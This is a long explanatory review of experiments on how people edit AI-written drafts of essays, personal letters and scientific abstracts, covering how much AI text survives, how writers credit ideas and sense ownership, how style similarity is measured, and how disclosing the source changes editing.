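A 250-word draft contains 246 five-word runs, and a tenth of them is about 25. One changed word can break five runs, as "streets" did in Ana's sentence, so five isolated changes can break 25. Rewriting *k* words in a row breaks *k* + 4 runs, so rewriting a single passage of 21 words, about one sentence, also breaks 25.

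| Edit to a 250-word AI draft | Runs lost | Runs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Five words changed, far apart | 25 | 90% |
| One passage of 21 words rewritten | 25 | 90% |
| First 25 words deleted | 25 | 90% |
| New passage of 40 words inserted in the middle | 4 | 98% |

The last row shows that high retention means a writer removed little, not that they added nothing. If the AI's draft says little about Ana's street market and she adds 40 words about it, she has put something of her own into the essay and still kept 98% of the draft's runs. A 300-word limit, though, leaves room for only about 50 more words on top of a 250-word draft.

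The average also doesn't show how people differed. If four writers in five submitted the draft untouched and the fifth kept half of it, the average would be 90%. Grammarly, which sells a writing assistant and so has a financial interest in the subject, describes a study in which students revised an AI draft. STEM students wrote more of their own text than other students but were just as likely to agree with the draft's position, so rewriting more doesn't necessarily mean disagreeing more.

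According to the same lesson, writers in the drafting group changed their draft more than people editing their own prose did, so the 90% doesn't necessarily show that people trust AI prose too much. Apparently few participants felt like revising anything, whoever had written it. They were paid online workers with a short essay to finish, and Gero and colleagues describe the task as having no clear stakes. People who write their own draft have also done some of their revising along the way. The low effort still has different results in the two cases, since people who leave their own draft alone end up with an essay in their own words.

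The retention figure also fits badly with the credit that writers gave. If 90% of the runs in a 250-word draft survive, at least 225 of its words do. Those words would make up only 57% of the final essay if it were almost 400 words long, which is well over the limit. Even a 200-word draft would require an essay of about 316 words. So if both figures are right, writers in the drafting group claimed credit for a good deal of text that the AI wrote. They may have been counting phrases that the AI took from their outline, or crediting themselves for directing the work, which isn't unreasonable. They may also have misjudged how little they changed.

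### Why credit the AI with ideas from one's own outline?

Writers in the drafting group made their outlines without help, and yet they credited the AI with about 27% of the ideas. The simplest explanation is that they were right. An outline for a short essay might be four lines long:

- in favour of closing the streets
- the street market
- shops need deliveries
- let vans in before ten

To expand the outline to 250 words, the AI has to say why a market is good for a neighbourhood, and it will probably also mention cleaner air or more trade for cafés. In an essay with eleven distinct points, three from the AI would already be 27% of the total.

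Ana would have had to find those extra points herself if she had written the draft. Writers return to their plan as they draft, as Flower and Hayes described, so they keep developing their ideas after they finish the outline. When the AI writes the draft, the new ideas that arise during drafting come from the AI. This would explain the otherwise surprising result that drafting brought in more AI ideas than planning help did.

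But writers may also have given the AI too much credit for the ideas. Gero and colleagues found that participants had trouble separating the ideas from the text once the AI had written fluent prose. One participant reportedly said that the ideas were their own but the result was not. Writers who judge whose ideas they are reading partly by who wrote the sentences will credit the AI with some ideas that were already in the outline.

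An experiment on memory suggests that people do reason this way. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, asked 184 people to think of five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans, and then to write one sentence about each idea. In both steps, participants alternated between working alone and using a chatbot, so the chatbot sometimes wrote the sentence for a participant's idea, and participants sometimes wrote sentences for the chatbot's ideas. A week later, they reread the sentences and said where each idea had come from.

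| Who had the idea | Who wrote the sentence | Correct about the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% |
| Person | Chatbot | 64.0% |
| Chatbot | Person | 37.7% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% |

People tended to credit an idea to whoever had written the sentence. They mistakenly credited their own ideas to the chatbot 36% of the time when the chatbot had worded them, and claimed the chatbot's ideas as their own 62% of the time when they had put those ideas into their own words.

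The memory experiment's result can't be applied directly to the essays, because Zindulka and colleagues waited a week before questioning participants, while Gero and colleagues asked soon after the writing. Participants in the memory experiment also saw only the finished sentences, not the original ideas, so the wording was the best clue they had. Someone who has just written an outline should remember it much better. Together, the two results suggest that the AI added ideas and that its wording also made a few of the writer's own ideas look like additions. Checking each draft against its outline, point by point, would show how much of the 27% reflects ideas the AI actually added.

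### The order or the amount

In the drafting group, the AI went first and contributed more text than in the revision group. Gero and colleagues link the loss of ownership to how much the AI contributed, since ownership was lower in the groups where writers credited more text and ideas to the AI. Their design can't separate the effect of order from the effect of amount, because the AI also wrote the most in the group where it went first.

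*PeerPen* (2026), a study of an AI tool for people who reply to others in online mental health communities, suggests that who writes first affects how much ownership the writer feels. One participant felt most ownership when they wrote a reply first and then had the tool strengthen it. Another felt that they were mostly cleaning up the tool's text and thought the reverse would have worked better. These are the impressions of a few interviewees, and people who write first usually also keep more of their own words, so order alone may not explain the difference.

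There is better evidence that the amount of AI text isn't the only thing that affects writers' sense of ownership. In *Who Owns the Text?* (Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, 2026), 176 people wrote an email without AI, a proposal with AI suggestions and a cover letter with suggestions from an AI "coach" called Emma. The AI offered one sentence at a time rather than a draft, only when the writer asked, and the writer could accept or ignore it. Even so, sense of ownership, averaged over four questions on a 7-point scale, was 1.03 points lower for the proposal and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter than for the email. Accepted suggestions made up about 30% of the text.

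Those two drops are hard to interpret because each kind of help always came with the same kind of document. People may feel less attached to a project proposal than to an email. Zhang and colleagues did randomise another part of the experiment, which makes its result more useful. Half of the participants supplied a sample of their earlier writing, and the AI imitated its style. These participants accepted more AI text, by about 5 percentage points, and felt more ownership, by 0.43 points. If ownership depended only on the number of AI words, it should have fallen. Perhaps supplying a writing sample also makes the result feel more personal, however good the imitation is.

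So *Write the bad first draft yourself* is too simple in claiming that ownership returns only when fewer of the AI's words remain. Its advice may still be good for someone using an ordinary chatbot that doesn't write like them.

### Whether a better essay makes up for it

AI-drafted essays scored 1.58 points higher for quality than essays people wrote alone, while help with planning added 0.16 points and help with revision added 0.10. The language model's scores closely matched those of human graders, so the gain is unlikely to reflect only a model's bias toward prose like its own.

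However, the scoring favours a chatbot. IELTS examiners give equal weight to how well an essay answers the question, its organisation, its vocabulary and its grammar. A language model is good at the last three almost regardless of what it argues. An essay that made an unusual point in plain words would gain little under criteria like these. If nine tenths of the draft survived, 7.27 is mostly a mark for the AI's writing. We can learn little from it about what the person added, and nothing about how well they could write the next essay alone.

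Writers who lose some sense of ownership don't always get a better text in return. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the proposals written with AI scored 0.28 points lower on a 7-point scale than the emails written without it, and the cover letters scored no better than the emails. The difference in genre also makes this comparison less certain, but there is no sign that AI improved the texts.

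Whether any gain is enough depends on what the text is for. If Ana needs a notice about bin collection, it doesn't matter whether she feels it is hers. But some writing is mainly for the writer. *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026) compared two kinds of AI help for people writing about things they were grateful for, an exercise meant to make them reflect. Participants found co-writing with the AI more usable than getting only guidance from it, but they credited themselves with more of the text when they had only guidance. Among the co-writers, those who took more suggestions felt less ownership and less control. The suggestions may not have caused this, since people with little to say may have taken more of them.

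*Optimized but Unowned* (Chi, Rietsche and colleagues, 2026) used personal goals to test directly whether quality can compensate. In early 2026, the researchers asked 470 people who had made no New Year's resolutions to write at least 100 words about their past year. Half of them, chosen at random, then wrote three goals of 30 to 50 words each. The others retyped, word for word, three goals that GPT-5.2 had written from their reflections, so that both groups did some typing.

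| | Own goals | AI's goals |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (1–5) | 3.70 | 4.69 |
| Felt ownership (1–7) | 6.22 | 4.19 |
| Commitment (1–7) | 6.05 | 4.53 |
| Acted on at least two goals within two weeks | 72.8% | 46.6% |

Quality means how specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound a goal was. A language model scored the goals, and human raters found a similar gap in a sample of 90. The last row covers the 332 people who came back after two weeks, about equally many from each group. They reported their own actions, which nobody verified. People also remembered the goals they had written themselves more accurately, although the AI's goals had more numbers and deadlines to remember.

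Chi and colleagues conclude that people lost motivation because they felt less ownership of the goals, not because the goals were worse. In their statistical models, differences in ownership account for most of the gap in commitment, and differences in quality account for none of it. But they didn't vary ownership separately from everything else, and a more ordinary explanation is that the AI may have picked the wrong goals. The reflection was about the past year and the instructions avoided mentioning goals, so the AI had to guess what each person wanted. Someone who wrote about a hard year at work might get three excellent career goals when they wanted to see more of their children. They would feel little ownership of those goals and wouldn't act on them, whether an AI or a human coach had made the wrong guess.

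Gero and colleagues' writers were better off on this point, because their outlines told the AI what they wanted to argue and they could change whatever it got wrong. The drop in motivation that Chi and colleagues found is therefore probably larger than it would be for someone who plans and edits. Still, their result is a good reason not to assume that a higher mark makes up for the loss when the writer has to do something with the text afterwards, such as take an exam on the same subject or defend a memo in a meeting. The loss may also fall on the people most drawn to AI drafts. Ownership dropped more among participants with less general confidence in their abilities, and in Li and colleagues' experiment the less confident writers would give up the most pay for a draft.

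Gero and colleagues didn't follow their writers after the essay. They also tested only one short genre, in which a model can generate respectable reasons for almost any position without any information about the person who holds it.

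## Vows, apologies and eulogies: editing an AI draft into one's own style

Wedding vows are harder for a chatbot to write than an essay about traffic, because the person hearing them knows how the speaker talks. Baumler and colleagues tested whether people can edit an AI draft of such a personal text until it sounds like them. By a computer's measure of style, the 81 people in the analysis moved the drafts towards their own style, but the edited texts still resembled the AI's writing more than their own. The writers didn't seem to notice, since they rated the edited texts as just as typical of them as the texts they had written alone. In future, 58 said they would prefer to work this way when their style matters.

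### Four drafts to edit and two texts to write alone

To choose the tasks, Baumler and colleagues asked 88 people which kinds of writing they most wanted to show their own style. The eight most popular were thank-you letters, apologies, speeches for weddings or birthdays, letters to old friends, condolences, messages of encouragement, wedding vows and eulogies. Participants in the main experiment each picked six of these and were randomly assigned four to edit from an AI draft and two to write alone. Because everyone did both and nobody chose which texts the AI would draft, the comparison avoids the self-selection that complicates Li and colleagues' results.

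Before each text, participants listed details to include, such as where the couple had met. For the editing tasks, the software sent this list to o4-mini, a 2025 model from OpenAI, and asked for a draft of about 150 words. Participants then spent at least two minutes editing the draft to make it sound like them. They couldn't ask the model for another version, so any change in style had to come from their own editing. The lists didn't give the drafts a personal style, since drafts based on one person's details were no more alike than drafts based on different people's.

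Baumler and colleagues recruited 100 people and decided in advance to exclude anyone who didn't finish or never edited a draft. That rule makes sense in a study of editing, but it removes people who may have been happy with the AI's style, so the results describe only those who were willing to change it.

### How to score a style

The style measure is LUAR, an embedding model trained on Reddit comments to place texts by the same author close together. This training doesn't require a definition of style, but the model may also learn to recognise authors by their favourite topics.

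In *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?*, Wang, Aggazzotti and colleagues (2023) tested how much topic matters by training versions of the model on texts with the nouns, main verbs, adjectives and adverbs hidden, nearly half of all the words. These versions recognised authors almost as well as the original, and sometimes better. The model therefore seems to rely mostly on style, although Wang and colleagues think some information about topic still gets through.

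Baumler and colleagues also tested six style models on their own participants' writing. The task was to match one text that a participant had written alone to the same person's other unaided text among 81 candidates. LUAR, the best of the six, ranked the right text first 45% of the time, compared with about 1% for guessing. That is impressive for short letters, but more than half the time LUAR scored a stranger's text as closer to the first text than the author's own.

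The main results are differences between average similarity scores, expressed as Hedges' *g*:

*g* ≈ (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread around their average. If editing raises the average similarity by 0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.10, *g* is 0.5. The full formula includes a correction for small samples, which hardly matters with hundreds of texts.

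Researchers often call an effect size of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but Lakens (2013) warns in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* that these labels are arbitrary. One alternative is to turn *g* into a probability. If both sets of scores follow bell curves with the same spread, a *g* of 0.55 means that a randomly chosen score from the group with the higher average has a 65% chance of being higher than one from the other group. For a *g* of 1.43, the chance is 84%.

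### Part of the way back

| Comparison | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|
| Similarity to the writer's unaided texts: after editing, compared with before | 0.55 |
| Similarity to AI text: after editing, compared with before | −0.41 |
| Edited text: similarity to the writer's unaided texts, compared with similarity to AI text | −1.43 |
| Similarity between different people's texts: edited, compared with unaided | 1.42 |
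| Similarity between different people's texts: edited, compared with AI drafts | −0.69 |
| Writers' own rating of how much a text sounds like them: edited, compared with unaided | 0.01 |

The first two rows show that editing worked, at least somewhat. Editing also moved texts more towards the editor's own style than towards other participants', so people weren't just making the drafts sound generally more human.

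The third row shows how much of the AI's style remained after editing. In most tasks, participants gave their own style the highest importance. In those tasks, editing raised the text's similarity to their unaided writing from about 0.51 to 0.56 and lowered its similarity to AI text from 0.73 to 0.69.

These scores are easier to judge with a realistic maximum. People don't write every letter in the same way, so even a perfect edit wouldn't score 1. Maier, Zaiss and Bayer (2026), in *Beating the Style Detector*, reanalysed the published data, with AI agents doing most of the work, and found that two unaided texts by the same person have an average similarity of 0.70. An edited text was therefore roughly as close to AI writing as one of a person's own texts is to another. In their calculation, which compares each text with only one unaided text, the drafts started at 0.498 and editing raised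 them to 0.546. The share of the gap that editing closed is

(0.546 − 0.498) / (0.701 − 0.498) = 24%.

Maier and colleagues confirmed the direction of all seven preregistered style comparisons, but some effect sizes changed, partly because the original paper doesn't fully specify how it averaged the similarities. They got −1.07 where the table shows −1.43. Baumler and colleagues got −2.30 with a second style model. The finding that edited texts stay closer to the AI is therefore much more certain than the size of the effect.

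Edited texts by different people also resembled one another more than their unaided texts did, though less than the unedited drafts did. An edited text was closer to other people's edited texts than to its own writer's unaided texts (*g* = 1.14). The similarity here is in style, whereas Li and colleagues found that AI-primary essays on the same topic were more alike in meaning.

### What people changed

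One participant edited an AI-drafted apology to a friend called Jennifer for shouting at her in an Italian restaurant. The participant changed "behavior" to "behaviour" and "realize" to "realise", and put "(wrongly)" before the claim that Jennifer had dismissed their worries. They also replaced "I regret causing you pain" with regret for upsetting her and "causing a bit of a scene in the restaurant to put it mildly!" These and other edits came to about 32 word changes per 100 words. The text's similarity to the participant's own writing rose by 0.20, and a commercial AI detector rated the draft almost certainly AI-written and the edited version almost certainly not.

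Another participant edited wedding vows much more lightly, making about 9 word changes per 100 words. "My love" became "My soon to be husband", and "love" replaced both the partner's "quick wit" and the couple's future "curiosity". The similarity score fell slightly. These edits may have mattered a great deal to the participant, but they did little to change the style of the vows.

Across the study, some people reworked the AI's sentences, while others kept them and added their own passages. Both approaches could raise the similarity score. Edited texts had five times as many contractions as the drafts. One participant replaced "Zoom" with "WhatsApp video call", and another added words from a traditional Church of England eulogy. Participants said they had corrected facts in about 31% of the texts, so not every edit was about style.

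People also disagreed about what sounded right. One person cut "an amazing spirit, one whose generosity knew no bounds" to "an amazing man", while another added "She will forever be a part of our lives". An editor of fiction might well cut that sentence as a cliché, but someone writing a eulogy may mean exactly that.

Editing an AI draft for quality is different from editing it into one's own style. For *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) hired 18 people with training in creative writing to improve 1,057 AI paragraphs, mostly fiction, by three models of the time. The writers made 8,035 edits, about eight per paragraph, and labelled each with the problem it fixed. The most common problems were awkward wording (28%), poor sentence structure (20%), unnecessary explanation (18%) and clichés (17%). Most edits replaced a phrase with another of similar length, and only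 8% were substantial additions.

Twelve of the writers later ranked versions of paragraphs they had not edited, without knowing which was which. The version a writer had edited came first 65% of the time, and the unedited one came last 60% of the time. Versions that an AI had edited fell in between. Other trained writers clearly thought skilled editing improved the AI's prose, but Chakrabarty and colleagues didn't measure whether the result sounded like the person who edited it.

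Their data do contain signs of individual taste. Three writers who edited the same paragraph all disliked its description of numbers "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle", but they changed it in different ways. One shortened it to "The numbers stared back", another made the numbers race each other upwards, and the third deleted the phrase.

### Two explanations for the gap

After each task, participants rated how well the text captured their voice and whether someone close to them would find it typical of them. Their edited texts scored higher than the drafts (*g* = 0.56) and the same as their unaided texts. The margin of error rules out a difference between these two of more than about a fifth of a standard deviation. Within each person's texts, LUAR's scores and the ratings tended to rise together, but only weakly (*r* = 0.244), so LUAR's scores account for about 6% of the variation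 in a person's ratings.

Perhaps the writers overlooked traces of the AI's style. Many people now associate em dashes with chatbots, and the writers deleted 23% of the 254 in the drafts. But they removed "exploring", "guiding" and "understanding" only twice each, though each word appeared some 15 to 30 times in the drafts and almost never in the unaided texts. It's easy to read past "understanding" in a condolence letter because nothing is wrong with the word, even if you might never have written it yourself.

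The other explanation is that LUAR's scores depend on things that people don't regard as their style. One participant added two lines to a draft, and the lines contained a misspelt word and two commas with no space after them. The text's similarity to the participant's own writing rose from 0.57 to 0.80, then fell to 0.70 when Baumler and colleagues corrected the typing. The participant had left out the space after every comma in their unaided texts, so the habit does help to identify them, but few people would say that it makes their writing sound like them.

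Different style models can also give conflicting results. Baumler and colleagues compared white participants with Hispanic and non-white participants who wanted their ethnicity to come across. When measured with LUAR, the AI drafts were closer to the second group's own writing, while another style model gave the opposite result. The groups were small, but both differences were statistically significant.

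De Wynter and Jauhar (2025) point out in *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* that poor agreement with human judgement is a known problem for measures of personal style, and they recommend combining several measures. Using a chatbot as judge instead of embeddings wouldn't necessarily help. *Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them* (2026) compared 32 measures with human ratings and found that, after calibration to those ratings, simple embeddings captured style at least as well as the best AI judges.

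The writers' ratings of how much the text sounded like them also have problems. Participants rated the draft and their edited version on the same page, which could have encouraged them to give the edited version a higher score. Baumler and colleagues had also promised a $3 bonus for keeping a consistent style, though everyone received it. The ratings were also strongly correlated with how willing people were to use the text (*r* = 0.774), so participants may partly have been rating how happy they were with it.

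In *When AI Writes for You, Can It Still Sound Like You?* (2026), an article from TRAILS, a research institute that supported the study, Baumler warns researchers not to suggest that a model knows better than people do what they sound like. That seems right for the writer's own satisfaction, but vows and apologies are for someone else, and Baumler and colleagues didn't ask any readers.

*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* offers some evidence from political writing. Its 1,501 participants wrote paragraphs about political questions, then edited AI versions until these reflected their opinions. They preferred the AI version 63% of the time. Readers who didn't know which version they had been given found the writers more confident, more optimistic and less angry when they read the AI version. So writers can approve a text that gives strangers a different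 impression of them. This may not apply to vows or eulogies that people edit heavily, because the participants left 77% of the AI paragraphs unedited, and a spouse or an old friend knows much more of the writer's own words than a stranger does.

Each explanation is probably true of different features. A missing space affects LUAR's results, but hardly any reader would care about it. A letter calmer than its writer ever is, however, might puzzle the friend who receives it.

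### Why 58 people would do it again

Fifty-eight people preferred editing an AI draft, 20 preferred writing alone, and 3 would use the AI's text unedited. Participants found that writing alone took somewhat more effort and time. Those who preferred editing cared more about efficiency and about the draft reliably including their details. Those who preferred writing alone cared more about originality, and complained more about drafts with nothing interesting in them than about the work of fixing the style. Ownership mattered about equally to both groups.

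Baumler and colleagues told participants to invent their details, to protect their privacy, and nobody was going to receive the letters. Someone apologising to an imaginary friend has no shared jokes to add and no reason to worry about how the friend will take it. People writing real vows or apologies would probably edit more, and the edited texts might end up closer to their own style. They might also be less willing to let a chatbot write the first draft.

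Another limitation, which probably matters less, is that participants wrote their unaided texts for different tasks from the ones they edited, and people don't write condolences the way they write birthday speeches. Baumler and colleagues say this may have made the edited texts seem less personal than they were. But each person's two unaided texts were also for different tasks, and their average similarity was still 0.70. The change of task therefore can't explain much of the gap between 0.70 and the edited texts' 0.55.

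### A draft that already imitates the writer

The drafts in this experiment were generic, and participants had to make them personal themselves. Maier and colleagues also tried having the model do some of the personalizing. They gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, two models from 2026, the same lists of details and one text each participant had written unaided, as a sample of their style. They scored the results against the participant's other unaided text, which the models had not seen.

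| | Similarity to the writer's unaided text | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini's draft | 0.498 | 0% |
| The same draft after the person edited it | 0.546 | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with one writing sample | 0.643 | 71% |
| GPT-5.5 with one writing sample | 0.649 | 74% |
| Another unaided text by the same person | 0.701 | 100% |

On almost four in five tasks, the imitation scored closer to the participant's own writing than the participant's edited text did. The models started from a sample of the participant's writing, while the participants started from a draft in someone else's style, so this doesn't show that models are better than people at sounding like those people. The newer models may also write better than o4-mini, and Maier and colleagues didn't test them without the sample.

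But the result does suggest that much of the AI style left in the edited texts came from the choice of starting draft. A person who began with one of these imitations would have less to fix, and might end up with a text in their own style without noticing every "understanding". They might also edit less, because the draft already sounded right. Maier and colleagues only scored the imitations with LUAR, so we don't know whether the participants would have thought the imitations sounded like them.

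## Scientific abstracts: how authors edit AI-written and human-written drafts

The experiments described so far can't show whether Ana would stay just as close to a draft by her sister, because people were given only chatbot drafts to edit. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Lee and colleagues gave all 297 participants finished abstracts of computer science papers to edit. About half of the participants got the researchers' published abstracts, and the rest got abstracts by GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI. About half of each group knew which kind they had. Nobody had to plan or write a first draft, so that effort can't explain any difference between the groups.

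Participants who didn't know whether AI or a human had written the abstracts changed the AI ones about a fifth less than the human ones, and reviewers accepted both kinds about equally often. The difference in editing was small compared with the differences between individual editors.

### An imaginary conference

Hazra and colleagues chose 45 papers published at leading conferences in 2024, on subjects from computer vision to security. For each paper, GPT-4o picked out about 1,000 words of important sentences from outside the abstract, then wrote a new abstract from them.

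The editors were people on Prolific who gave computer science as their subject and had at least a bachelor's degree. The paper calls them domain experts, though four in five were still students. Each person was randomly assigned to one of four conditions, with abstracts written by AI or by humans and the source either hidden or disclosed. Each edited three abstracts with the excerpts alongside, for a total of 891 edited abstracts.

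Each participant earned $15 for about an hour's work, plus another $15 if at least two of three reviewers accepted one of their three abstracts, picked at random. This gave them more reason to revise than the writers in Gero and colleagues' experiment, who had little. The editing software recorded every keystroke and blocked copying, to stop people from giving the task to a chatbot. Some apparently did so anyway. When Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the keystrokes in *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, they dropped 22 sessions that they judged to be AI-assisted.

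The 159 reviewers, mostly graduate students, compared each edited abstract with the published one without knowing whether a person or an AI had written the draft. They rated how well the edited version represented the research on a scale from 0 to 100. A score of 50 meant the two versions were equally good, and any higher score counted as a vote to accept.

This comparison weakens the blinding, because a lightly edited human abstract looks very much like the published one next to it, while an AI abstract has different sentences throughout. The scoring rule is also odd for human abstracts. If an editor left one unchanged, the reviewer saw the same text twice and would naturally give it a 50, which counted as a rejection.

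### How much people changed

| Draft | Source | Average edit distance (characters) | Standard deviation | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | hidden | 310 | 353 | 73.0% |
| Human | disclosed | 248 | 295 | 73.6% |
| AI | hidden | 245 | 307 | 70.6% |
| AI | disclosed | 211 | 228 | 77.3% |

An edit distance of 245 is roughly a sixth of the length of an AI abstract that the paper prints in full, which has about 1,500 characters. The standard deviations are mostly larger than the averages, and an edit distance can't be negative, so most editors probably changed less than the average and a few rewrote a great deal. A commercial detector still classed about four in five of the edited AI abstracts as AI-written.

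When the source was hidden, the amount of editing differed by 65 characters between human and AI abstracts (p = 0.038). That test appears to treat the three abstracts each person edited as independent. But Hazra and colleagues found that the amount of editing depended much more on the editor than on the abstract, so someone who rewrote one abstract probably rewrote all three. The p-value therefore understates the uncertainty.

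The gap seems to be partly because the AI abstracts were easier to read. Participants gave them an average of 73 out of 100 for readability, compared with 68 for the human ones, and they edited an abstract less if they found it readable, whether AI or a person had written it. However, they gave these ratings after editing, so some may have rated a text as readable because they had changed little of it.

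Participants with doctorates, by contrast, edited the AI abstracts more heavily than the human ones (p = 0.012). Hazra and colleagues suggest that experienced academics are better at spotting the quirks of AI writing. This is plausible because the trained writers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study agreed on seven kinds of recurring fault in AI prose, although that prose was mostly fiction.

The doctorate result is much less certain than the overall one. People with a master's degree or higher account for only 37% of the editing data, and those with doctorates for even less. The public registration of the experiment in *Accepted with Revisions* (Hazra, 2025) lists the number and type of edits and the reviewers' decisions as the main outcomes and doesn't mention education. The researchers also looked for differences by gender, trust in AI and experience with AI tools, and with that many comparisons,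 a difference could easily appear by chance.

### One abstract, four editors

The paper's example is an abstract about LAMM, a model for generating and reshaping 3D objects such as human heads. The published abstract opens with the model and reports that it can generate more than 60 detailed shapes a second on a single processor thread. GPT-4o's version opens with the importance of 3D shapes, mentions "faster CPU-based execution" without giving a figure, and ends with the claim that LAMM will "democratize access" to 3D modelling.

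| Draft | Source | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Human | hidden | 300 |
| Human | disclosed | 100 |
| AI | hidden | 99 |
| AI | disclosed | 120 |

The two people who edited the AI abstract mostly replaced words and short phrases. Their changes included "provide" for "achieve", "overcomes" for "circumvents" and "challenges" for "issues". The person who edited the human abstract without knowing its source replaced the whole sentence about how the model learns. Reviewers rejected the version of the AI abstract edited by the person who didn't know its source and accepted the version edited by the person who did.

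These are four different people, so their personal habits could explain all the differences. In this example, the editor who knew that the abstract came from an AI made more changes than the one who didn't, which doesn't match the averages.

### What changes when people know the source

On average, people edited human abstracts less when they knew a human had written them (p = 0.045), perhaps because they hesitated to rewrite an expert's work. They also edited AI abstracts less when they knew the source, but that difference could be due to chance. Hazra and colleagues write in their conclusion that AI abstracts got more edits once people knew the source, but their averages show fewer.

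When both sources were disclosed, the gap between human and AI abstracts was 37 characters and no longer statistically significant. Hazra and colleagues describe this as convergence, but a gap can lose significance without shrinking much. By a rough calculation from the averages and standard deviations, the gap shrank by about 28 characters, with a standard error of about 40, so we can't tell whether disclosure brought the two kinds of draft closer together.

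The effect of disclosure may depend on what people think of AI. Among participants who said they would use AI for this kind of writing, those who knew an abstract was AI-generated edited it much less than those who didn't know. Disclosure made little difference among participants who said they wouldn't.

Disclosure also seems to have changed the kind of editing people did. Da Silva and colleagues divided the keystrokes into bursts, which ended when the editor paused for more than two seconds or moved to another part of the text. They sorted the bursts by what the editor was doing. The table shows two of their four categories for people with a master's degree or higher.

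| Share of editing bursts | Source hidden | Source disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| AI abstract: restructuring | 38% | 22% |
| AI abstract: replacing words or phrases | 23% | 41% |
| Human abstract: restructuring | 25% | 36% |
| Human abstract: replacing words or phrases | 36% | 18% |

Da Silva and colleagues interpret this as stigma, with educated editors unwilling to do deeper work on a text they know an AI wrote. These editors may instead have been looking for words that sounded like a chatbot's, which would be a sensible way to edit a draft labeled as AI-written. People with only a bachelor's degree showed no such switch.

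Beliefs about the source can matter in translation too. *Does the perceived source of a translation* (Li and Daems, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which Daems and Macken misled professional translators about whether a text came from a human or a machine. The translators made the most changes to machine translations they believed were human, and improved these the most. If that holds for other kinds of writing, telling people that a draft is AI-generated won't necessarily make them check it more thoroughly.

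### Does more editing help?

Reviewers accepted 73.0% of the human-written abstracts and 70.6% of the AI-written ones when the editors didn't know the source. The margin of error on this difference is about 8 percentage points, so the experiment rules out a large disadvantage for AI drafts but not a modest one.

Abstracts with more edits were more likely to be accepted. Hazra and colleagues use this to help explain why acceptance of AI abstracts rose from 70.6% to 77.3% when editors knew the source, a difference that wasn't quite significant (p = 0.081). But editors who knew the source made fewer changes on average, so by this explanation their abstracts should have been accepted less often. These editors may have chosen their edits better, or the rise may have been due to chance.

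The link between editing and acceptance doesn't prove that the edits helped. People chose how much to edit, and those who edited a lot may simply have been more careful or better writers. For human abstracts, the scoring rule also put people who changed nothing at a disadvantage.

Da Silva and colleagues found little sign that editing improved the writing. They scored the abstracts on 25 features of clear prose, such as how early the main verb comes and how well one sentence connects to the next. Before editing, the AI abstracts had clearer sentences and the human ones had better connections between sentences, and both differences remained afterwards. People tended to improve weak passages and make strong ones worse, but this could happen whatever their skill, because almost any change to a passage with an unusually high or low score is likely to move the score towards the average.

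The same researchers had GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, two 2026 models, edit the abstracts, as a chatbot does in human-primary writing. Given a list of the features that would be scored, the models improved the sentences but not the connections between them. They brought the weakest abstracts up to about average and made some of the best ones less coherent. When asked to change a single phrase, they often rewrote more than that. A person who asks a chatbot for a small correction may therefore need to check the surrounding sentences too.

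### When light editing makes sense

Leaving most of a draft alone is reasonable if the draft is good enough to be accepted. These editors had money at stake, and they also made fewer changes to human-written abstracts that they found readable, so their light editing doesn't show that they had stopped thinking.

In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?*, Do, Mirani and colleagues (2026) asked 30 beginners to write audio descriptions, which tell blind viewers what is happening in a video. The beginners finished sooner and found the work easier when the AI drafts were better, and they deleted and rewrote more when the drafts were worse. But they didn't always correct subtle inaccuracies, and the draft's wording sometimes limited how much they changed it.

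A readable abstract can also leave out something important. *Can ChatGPT assist authors with abstract writing in medical journals?* (2024) compared 62 published abstracts of medical trials with versions by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The trial's main outcome appeared in 97% of the published abstracts but only 56% of GPT-4's, and the criteria for who could take part appeared in 76% and 18%, respectively. Newer models probably do better. Still, an editor who checks only whether the sentences read well won't notice a missing result. Adding it can take just one short sentence, so the edit distance can be small even when the editor has checked the draft carefully.

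### Someone else's draft

The experiment's main limitation is that the human draft was a stranger's abstract, which had already been peer reviewed and described research the editor knew only from an excerpt. In human-primary writing, Ana would start from her own draft and know what she meant to say.

Whether an AI draft gets more or less editing could depend on who wrote the draft it is compared with. In Gero and colleagues' experiment, writers reportedly changed an AI draft more than people changed their own prose. In the abstract experiment, people changed the AI draft less than a stranger's. Both could be true if people are most willing to rewrite a stranger's work and least willing to rewrite their own. The abstract experiment is therefore some evidence that people stay closer to an AI draft than to another person's, but it can't show how Ana's abstract would have turned out if she had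 written the first version.

A trial now under way comes closer to that question. August (2026), in *AI in Writing*, plans to produce 30 working papers, referee reports and editorial letters in groups of three similar documents. Within each group, the documents are randomly assigned to three methods: August writes one without AI, drafts one before asking an AI for improvements, and has an AI draft one from August's main points. The research is meant to stay the same whichever method is used. The outcomes include citations and acceptance by journals.

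The trial is due to end in April 2027, and August hasn't published any results. It has ten documents per arrangement, all by one person, so it could detect only very large effects. It also won't show how much of an AI draft an academic would choose to keep, because the rules allow August to correct facts in the AI's drafts but not to rewrite them substantially.

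## Advertisements and short stories: who supplies the idea and who writes it out

People writing an advertisement or a short story choose the idea as well as the wording, whereas people editing a scientific abstract mostly choose the wording, because they can't change what the research found. A chatbot can supply the idea, the wording or both. In one experiment, ads that experts made with an AI ghostwriter did worse than ads that experts wrote alone. In another, ChatGPT drafted stories from its own plans or from students' plans, and the stories based on students' plans were more varied.

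### Ghostwriter or sounding board

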